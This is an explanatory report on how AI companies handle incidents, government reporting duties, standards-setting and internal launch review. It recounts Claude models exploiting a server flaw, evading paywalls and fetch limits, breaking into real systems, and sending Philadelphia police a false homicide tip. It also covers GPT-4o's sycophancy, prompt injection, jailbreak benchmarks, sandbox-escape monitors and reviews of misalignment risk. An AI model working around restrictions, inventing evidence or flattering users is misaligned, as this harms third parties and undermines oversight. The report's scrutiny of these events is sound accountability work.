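Microsoft may first learn of a problem from its own monitoring or from outsiders. Its software searches Microsoft 365 Copilot logs for signs of attack, such as a jailbreak spread over several messages. The Microsoft Security Response Center investigates reported flaws and decides which ones need a full case. In 2025, Microsoft also wrote standard playbooks for 13 topics so that the centre, product groups and lawyers follow the same process when an AI incident occurs. Staff rehearse the playbooks in drills. Involving lawyers early helps because some legal deadlines are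 only a few days long.

In one case that Microsoft describes, outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the Unified Audit Log, the central record of what users and administrators do in Microsoft 365. A separate logging system had captured the activity, so investigators could search more than 90 million security logs for affected customers. They found no evidence of harm or confirmed exploitation, and Microsoft repaired the audit log.

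That repair was enough to contain the problem. In other cases, a company might turn off a feature, tighten a filter or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. Microsoft's account of the audit-log case doesn't mention telling customers that their records had been incomplete. A bank or hospital that relied on those records for compliance might have wanted to know, even without an attack.

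Microsoft now uses the same logging system to search for threats more quickly. It also adjusted the safeguards in its Copilots after studying other reports from 2025. Many of those reports concerned prompt injection, including instructions hidden in audio, images and QR codes, and a growing number involved coding agents. A team preparing a new assistant can add these attacks to its tests before launch. Adjusting a filter protects only the products that use it, whereas a new requirement in the Responsible AI Standard would apply to every team building that kind of product.

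### What Microsoft's incident counts include

The centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them, roughly one in 18, became full AI safety or security cases. The most frequent subjects were malicious use, weapons of mass destruction and command injection (tricking software into running an attacker's commands). This suggests that the 11,000 total covers reports about AI, not all of the centre's security work.

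Many of the 600 cases were not incidents either. Microsoft classified 28% as not a vulnerability and 7.4% as not a safety harm, and it could not reproduce another 4.5%. If these percentages refer to the 600 cases, about 360 remain. The largest groups among them were disclosure of information (21.3% of all cases) and harm derived from AI (13%).

A case can also concern a flaw that a researcher demonstrated and nobody exploited. The counts are therefore good evidence that people use the reporting channel, but they don't show how often Microsoft's AI hurt someone. A rise in reports could be a good sign if it meant researchers found the channel worth using.

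### What companies must report to governments

Companies must also notify a government of the most serious incidents. The European deadlines in the table come from the Code of Practice and bind its signatories. The AI Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

| Rules | What the company must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
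| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | The same | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | The same | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | The same | 15 days |
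| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

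The European deadlines apply to the first report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

California and New York define a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
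- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Under these definitions, the same event can require a report under one set of rules but not another. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory of the Code has five days to tell the AI Office, but neither state requires a report. If a chatbot encourages a user to take their own life and the user does so, the Code would require a report within ten days. The states probably would not require one, because one death falls far short of their threshold for catastrophic risk and the developer may not have lost control of the model.

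The states' rule can also require a report when the Code might not. If a model that only employees use hid its actions from the company's monitors, and the company concluded that the model could do something far worse, California would require a report within 15 days. The Code might not require one, because nobody would yet have suffered any of the harms it lists. The states' rule is better at catching a warning sign, though it leaves the developer to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

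Some events would fall under all three sets of rules. Suppose that in 2027 a model acting without human oversight attacks a power grid, causing irreversible disruption and more than $1 billion in damage, and its developer learns of this on 1 March. The first report is due in Brussels by 3 March, in New York by 4 March and in California by 16 March. If lives are still in danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority by 2 March, which leaves about a day to decide what happened and which rules apply.

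### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
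- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

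Philadelphia's police department confirmed one case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up sample tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named there, although the page didn't describe the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was told not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

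On 7 October, Anthropic told the police about a false homicide tip that its model had sent to their unsolved murder website 81 days earlier, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It is unclear how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. A delay in noticing it would call for better monitoring, while a delay in reporting it would call for faster notification.

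Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. That seems fair of the Philadelphia case, but the outcome there depended on the police website treating the tip as spam, not on Anthropic's safeguards. A more convincing tip could have wasted investigators' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

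The company attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the models that avoided a fee or a limit on web access, but it fits the false tip less well because nobody had told the model not to submit forms. Training a model to respect restrictions would not, by itself, stop it from inventing evidence when its instructions do not cover the situation.

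### Why earlier checks could miss the tip

Anthropic had already increased its monitoring after a more serious set of incidents. In four cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and turned up three. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that staff discovered only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other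 cases of similar or worse severity.

The second search was much more thorough, but a search for serious break-ins could still miss a false police tip. When Claude reviews Claude's conduct, it may also share the blind spots of the models it is checking. The discovery of the fourth incident shows that outside scrutiny can help even before an outsider reaches any conclusions, since staff found the missing transcripts because they had to prepare them for someone else.

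Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a filter that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The filter would probably not have caught the Philadelphia tip, because the task required web access and the model didn't have to break out of anything.

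After finding the newer cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also reports. It plans to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). It is also changing how it trains its models. The suspension protects outsiders immediately, but it makes tests of web agents less realistic. Reviewers of the next model may know less about how it behaves on live websites, unless they can build convincing copies of them.

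### Which reporting duties applied

The false tip almost certainly did not trigger California's reporting duty. It caused no death or injury and was far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. The model deceived the police, but the law's rule on deception covers models that deceive their own developer. Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also may not have used enough training compute to count as a frontier model. New York's duty had not yet taken effect, and its definition would have led to the same result.

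The Code of Practice probably did not require a report either, since the tip caused no serious harm to health, property or infrastructure. Anthropic could not rely as easily on the AI Act's exemption for tests, because Haiku 4.5 was already on sale.

The server case comes closer to requiring a report, because running commands on someone else's server without permission could be a cybersecurity breach, and the Code gives companies five days to report a serious one. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, which suggests it would not call the breach serious. The earlier break-ins could more easily be called serious. However, California usually would not require the company to report even those unless they caused death or injury, or showed a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way.

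Anthropic therefore seems to have published the Philadelphia case voluntarily. OpenAI had disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour the month before, according to Fortune, so such disclosures may be becoming normal. They are useful because they cover failures below the legal thresholds, but companies choose what to publish and when.

The police department's complaint also points to a gap in the laws. The reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company that takes two months to notice an incident may still report it on time. None of the three sets of rules gives the affected organisation a general right to be told. A duty to notify such organisations within a few days of discovery would be a modest addition, and it would have given Philadelphia's police a clear standard for judging Anthropic. It would not speed up detection, which would require rules on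 monitoring.

### How employees can report concerns

An employee may notice a problem that monitoring misses, or disagree with a decision not to report one. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names, and choose who receives the report. The company must investigate promptly, take proportionate action if it confirms a breach, and keep a record of its findings. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify the board but can choose whether to tell the public.

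Anthropic also promises protection from retaliation to people who make reports. Its contracts must not use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns publicly. These protections are valuable, but the reporting process covers only breaches of one policy on catastrophic risk. A researcher who spotted the false tip on 19 July would have found a real problem, but probably not one that breached that policy.

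SB 53 makes some of this a legal requirement. Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors of reports at least quarterly. A developer may not retaliate against a protected employee who takes information to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. This protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

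SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a safety tester who reports that the company missed a reporting deadline. An older California law would protect a salesperson who reported the same thing to a government agency, because it covers any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to one. But if the model is dangerous and the company has broken no law, the salesperson has much weaker protection.

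The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees, former employees and some contractors who report a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, which could be difficult for someone who fears that managers will hide the evidence.

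The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as staff, and they can report directly to the authorities. The AI Office has run a confidential online channel for such reports since November 2025. People who go to the press are protected in fewer cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger.

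## How companies help write standards and then apply them

AI laws leave many practical questions open, such as how to check training data for bias and which records to keep. Companies often look to standards for answers. A standard is a document that sets out requirements, methods or terms that experts have agreed on and many organisations can use. Committees write most standards, and many of their members come from the companies that build AI.

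The EU AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk and requires the developer to examine its training data for bias. A standard can set out the steps of that examination. The company's own framework, which it can change without asking anyone, assigns the steps to particular employees. A benchmark is a fixed test that produces a score, such as how often the software ranks a man above an equally qualified woman. Only the law is binding from the start, but a standard becomes hard to ignore when a law refers to it or customers insist on it.

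| Process | Who writes the text | What a company does with it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk management framework | NIST, with public comments | Organises its risk work around four functions | Version 1.0 dates from 2023; a draft successor is out for comment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee of experts from national standards bodies | Builds a management system, which an auditor can certify | In use since December 2023 |
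| European harmonised standards | A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | Follows them to gain a presumption that it meets the AI Act | A standard on quality management gained legal effect in October |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | The forum's member companies | Uses it as advice on severe risks | Work continues on advanced cyber risks |
| MLCommons benchmarks | A consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups | Tests a system and receives a grade | Expanding to more languages and to jailbreaks |
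| Hiroshima reporting framework | A task force led by the OECD | Answers a public questionnaire | Version 2.0 appeared in May |

### From a drafting group to a product team

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary. Its four functions are govern (setting policies and responsibilities), map, measure and manage. Microsoft sent NIST feedback on drafts of the framework. After NIST published it, Microsoft aligned its own programme with the four functions and sorted the requirements in its Responsible AI Standard under map, measure and manage, the steps its product teams follow.

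For an engineer, the mapping function begins with the few factual questions described earlier. Microsoft also added its own central check before release to confirm that the team has dealt with the risks.

Companies' influence on the NIST framework is harder to document than their use of it. Microsoft does not identify any passage that its comments changed, so it is unclear how much of the framework reflects its practice. Google (2025) also drew on the framework for its list of AI risks. Customers and regulators can compare two companies more easily when both use the same terms, but NIST sets no pass mark, so one company may measure a risk far more thoroughly than the other.

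Laws reach product teams through the company's internal standard. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws to test whether its rewritten Standard would hold up as the rules changed. If three laws each require a record of tests before release, Microsoft can write one requirement that satisfies the strictest of them, and engineers don't need to read the laws themselves. But if the company's lawyers misread a law, the mistake will affect every product.

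Politics can also change a standard. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The four functions remain, so companies can probably keep the structure of their internal rules. But a company that wants its teams to keep testing for misinformation may have to write that requirement itself.

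### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. According to CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, the standard has 38 controls under nine objectives, and each organisation selects the controls that apply to it. Microsoft calls itself a key contributor to the standard's conception and development, and Google also contributed. Microsoft has also led work on risk management and conformity assessment (how to check that an organisation meets a standard) in the international committee on AI standards.

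To get a certificate, a company undergoes a two-stage audit by an accredited certification body, which then returns for periodic checks (DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*). Certification bodies have their own standard, which covers how to calculate the length of an audit and how to suspend or withdraw a certificate, among other topics (iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*).

Microsoft obtained its first certificates in early 2025, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. It now lists nine certified systems, including GitHub Copilot and Copilot Health, and uses a single audit framework for all of them.

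The certificate is good evidence that a company has a process for managing AI risks and that an outsider has examined it, but it does not show that any particular model is safe. ISO QSL (2026), a certification body, explains that the standard is not a standard for AI tools, and that a company uses the management system to "decide what good looks like". Suppose one company tolerates harmful advice from its chatbot in one conversation in 10,000 and another tolerates it in one in 100. Both could earn a certificate if they set their limits properly, tested against them and acted on the results, although the second chatbot might give harmful advice 100 times as often.

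Buyers also need to check what a certificate covers. The certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger company, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The nine systems on Microsoft's list are applications and platforms, not models such as MAI-Image-2.

Even a certified product can have serious flaws, such as the audit-log flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier. The certificate is still useful to a hospital that buys such software, because it suggests that the supplier has people and procedures ready when somebody reports a flaw.

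### How European standards gain legal force

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a legal presumption that a company meets the AI Act. A harmonised European standard can, and European Commission officials have described how it gets that status:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, for standards on particular parts of the Act.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts.
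3. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and its own request.
4. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

The European Parliament or a member state can still object after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. During the drafting stage, people in a member country can comment in a public enquiry even if they don't belong to their national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)

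The Commission's current request for standards covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software. It does not cover frontier models themselves, for which the Code of Practice serves a similar purpose. A company like Microsoft may therefore follow the Code for a model and a harmonised standard for a hiring product that uses the model.

On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286:2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) described it as the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI systems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals with management, but following it brings a legal benefit that ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not.

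JTC 21 has been working since June 2021. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the Act will take full effect only in 2028 (European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), since updated). In October, the Commission proposed to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even four years is slow for AI, since a standard begun four years before the proposal would have predated ChatGPT.

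The proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications written outside the official standards bodies, under certain conditions. This could bring in newer methods sooner, but it might also give industry groups another way to influence what the law accepts.

### Industry guidance, shared tests and public questionnaires

The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, works much faster because its members are the companies that will use its guidance. It publishes advice on testing for and reducing biological and cyber risks, and pays for laboratory experiments on biological safeguards. Members have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

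Google says the forum's publications "reference and support Google research" and gives a brief on thresholds for safety frameworks as an example. Google's own safety framework depends on such thresholds. Google's research therefore helped shape industry guidance that Google can then cite in support of its methods. This is a sensible way to spread a good method, but a regulator should not treat the guidance as independent confirmation that the method works.

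MLCommons includes companies, academics and civil society groups. Google is a founding member, and Microsoft works on several of its projects. MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts and gives each system a grade. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts hidden, which matters because a company that helps design a test could otherwise train its model on the questions.

A newer MLCommons benchmark measures how much a system's safety declines when testers use jailbreaks, a decline Microsoft calls the "resilience gap". Suppose a system handles 95% of dangerous requests safely in an ordinary test and 75% under attack. Its gap, measured as a simple difference, is 20 percentage points. A second system that scores 60% and 55% has a gap of only 5 points, so a buyer who saw only the gaps would choose it, even though it is less safe in both tests.

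Companies reporting under the Hiroshima framework submit descriptions instead of scores. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the framework to follow up on a code of conduct that the G7 agreed for developers of advanced AI. Microsoft and Google both filed reports in April 2025. Both answered yes when asked whether they used incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. Those answers don't show how many incident reports they studied or what they changed as a result.

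Microsoft then joined the task force that wrote version 2.0, so it helped draft questions that companies like itself will answer. The new version has a simpler reporting process, covers agents and explains more clearly how it applies to different kinds of company. More than 50 organisations have pledged to report under it. Participation is voluntary and companies describe themselves, but journalists and regulators can check the public answers later. A misleading answer about catastrophic risk could also break California's law.

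### Whether companies write the rules they will be judged by

In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accused corporations in *Bias baked in* of writing the rules for their own AI products "behind closed doors". It found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it examined represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*), while 16% represented academia and 9% civil society (*Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*).

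Corporate Europe Observatory was especially worried that the AI standards deal with fundamental rights. Its *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) pointed out that harmonised standards had previously dealt with technical matters such as machine safety or chemicals in toys. A laboratory can measure how much of a chemical a toy contains, but technical expertise alone cannot settle how much unequal treatment to allow from a hiring system, because that is partly a political question.

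The count is incomplete, however, because JTC 21 has more than 300 experts, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). If the total were exactly 300 and included the 143, about 79 experts would be known to come from companies or consultancies, and the affiliations of 157 would be unknown. The business share of the whole committee could then be anywhere from 26%, if none of those 157 came from business, to 79%, if all of them did.

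Outsiders cannot easily narrow that range, because CEN and CENELEC did not disclose who takes part. The European Commission has told the campaigners that it holds no documents showing the experts' affiliations. This weakens the Commission's oversight, since it is hard to judge a committee's balance without knowing who employs its members. The Commission does receive a report every six months on how CEN and CENELEC have included small companies and civil society groups.

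In its defence, the European Commission (2025) named several such groups that take part, including ETUC, the consumer body ANEC and the children's rights group 5Rights. It said far more of them were involved than in standards for other product-safety laws. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. Companies therefore don't have the final say, but the Commission cannot rewrite the technical content, so the people who draft a standard still decide which methods the Commission gets to review.

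Some of the criticism comes from industry. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists unequal participation and influence in the committees among the problems facing AI companies, along with high annual compliance costs. Robert Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of Germany's AI association, so he has a business interest in the rules. His involvement still suggests that the dispute is partly between large and small companies.

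The best argument for letting companies help write standards is that they have knowledge and access that outsiders lack. Developers see unreleased models, attack logs and failed safeguards. A committee without them might require a test that nobody can run, or overlook an attack that engineers deal with every week. Microsoft says it brings this kind of practical experience to the international committee.

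That is a good reason to include company experts in standards work, but a poor reason to give them a majority or keep their employers secret. Companies can also fix the lack of access, as OpenAI did when it gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent. With similar access, independent experts could contribute much more to standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open the committees' minutes to the public. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records her decision of 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful, but she encouraged the Commission to push the standards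 bodies towards greater transparency. Publishing the names of employers and clients would be a good start, because it would keep the technical knowledge on the committee and let outsiders see whose interests its members might represent.

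## Whether internal review changes what companies release

Internal review has changed a release if the model would otherwise have gone out sooner, to more people or with weaker safeguards. Outsiders rarely know what would have happened otherwise, because companies publish their frameworks and announce the models they launch but seldom describe a launch that reviewers objected to. The available evidence is scored documents, a few launches described in detail, outside reviews and interviews with staff, and each covers only part of the question.

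### What the frameworks put in writing

The most detailed comparison of companies' documents comes from SaferAI, which rates how AI developers manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and up to 100% for an exemplary treatment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked every score for consistency.

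Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored above 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit: Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50%.

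The documents were much better on the launch decision itself. Most companies had written down how they decide whether to launch, and nine scored at least 50% for explaining it. Far fewer had given anyone outside that decision the job of challenging it or checking later that the safeguards worked.

These scores rate published text, not practice. Microsoft got 24% for governance even though it reviews thousands of AI products a year, because the researchers read only its frontier framework. Google DeepMind got 11%, partly because version 3.0 of its framework replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The councils may have kept meeting as before. The scores can also overstate practice. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic's scores describe version 2.2 of its policy, which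 it replaced in February 2026.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that scored highest on several governance criteria. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight companies in late 2025 for its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+. The institute found no public safety framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention audits, and xAI's did not name a body to oversee the work.

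The institute assessed Google's oversight arrangements using version 2.0 of the framework, which still named the councils. Google therefore looks better organised in the index than in SaferAI's study, although both describe it in the same year. A company can improve its standing in either comparison by writing a fuller document, without changing its launches.

### Two launches that review did not stop

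OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare inside account of a launch decision, in this case for a failed update to GPT-4o. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

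Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, so no measurement supported the testers' concern. The company sided with the trial users and later called this the wrong decision.

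The reviewers had noticed something, and the decision-makers knew about it but weighed it badly. A trial that measures whether people like a model is a poor check on flattery, because a flattering model will probably do well in it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't help either, because it has no threshold for sycophancy.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the trial results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, build tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some updates early. The episode is good evidence that a public failure can change internal review. It is harder to establish whether the new rule changes releases, because the evidence would have to be a launch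 that OpenAI stopped on its testers' judgement despite favourable metrics.

In an earlier case, in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up this joint board to approve the release of OpenAI's most capable models. Kevin Roose reported the unapproved test in the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version and that the board had approved the tests only afterwards.

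An employee stopped one of OpenAI's independent directors in a hallway after a board meeting and mentioned the missed approval, according to Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), in the Wall Street Journal. Management had not told the independent directors about it.

A later approval could not protect the people who had already used the model. The case also shows that a small trial can go ahead without approval from the body that approves releases if the product team does not think of the trial as a release. Because Microsoft confirmed what happened, the case is strong evidence that the companies broke their own rule once. But the test took place before either company had published a frontier safety framework, so it is a poor guide to how often such breaches happen now.

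### Launches that companies delayed or limited

Companies have also held models back. In 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities and gave it to selected partners, who could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The public did not get a model from the Mythos line until June, when Anthropic released Fable 5.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Dario Amodei counts the delay among several safety measures that were "very costly to us commercially". Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's warnings about AI. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures cost Anthropic a lot, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced it to act in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. For instance, a developer short of computing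 power might limit a model that it could not have offered to everyone anyway.

Even so, giving up sales is better evidence that internal review changes releases than a sentence in a framework is. The restriction on Mythos Preview also suited the danger, because it kept anonymous users from using the model.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra to strengthen its safeguards, described earlier, also suggests that internal review can affect releases. The June restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are not evidence about internal review, because both companies were ready to release the models before the government intervened.

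More often, a review changes a model's protections but not its launch date. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group examined GPT-5 in 2025, it concluded that the model's reasoning version had reached the High threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI therefore had outsiders attack the safeguards before it released the model. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added protection against universal jailbreaks and theft of the weights, after tests showed that the model substantially increased the risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon.

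Internal review had a milder effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. Google found that the model had passed the company's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks and might reach the critical level within months. It sped up work on safeguards and began putting its response plan in place, but kept the model available. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) called it "chilling" that Google alone had set the threshold, judged whether the model crossed it and chosen how to respond.

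These cases are good evidence that internal tests affect safeguards and access, but they are a poor guide to how often reviewers prevail, because companies choose which cases to publicise. The public is likely to hear about a delay that makes a company look careful, but usually learns that executives dismissed an objection only if the launch goes badly or somebody leaks it. Developers also have no general duty to announce models they drop.

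### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside reviewers can test whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, which neither scored documents nor launch stories reveal. METR has done this repeatedly with Anthropic's Risk Reports.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think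 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The second half of that verdict matters more than the first to anyone relying on internal review. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities weakens with each more capable successor. Anthropic's reviewers may have reached the right answer in July using methods that would not detect when that answer changes.

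Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither. Its comments led only to minor changes and did not alter the conclusions.

Two weeks later METR published a deeper examination of another part of the same report, on the risk that AI might automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but disagreed about the warning signs. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Missing an early warning can do harm later even if the risk is low today. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page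 document, had already noted that Anthropic sounded less sure about this risk than before, because its best tests no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones.

Outside criticism has also led Anthropic to revise its reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated-research section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that took the planned changes into account. In a 2025 trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared alongside a review by other colleagues and one by METR. Anthropic shared drafts with its outside reviewers, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes, and both sides revised their documents.

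None of these reviews could have affected the launch of the models they covered. The November review appeared 113 days after the date it examined. METR may not regard this as a defect, because in a progress report that June, METR (2026) judged periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than reviews of single models at release. A periodic assessment can include models that only the company's staff use, and reviewers do not have to finish it before a launch. But a dangerous model could be on sale for months before an outsider disputes the company's reasoning.

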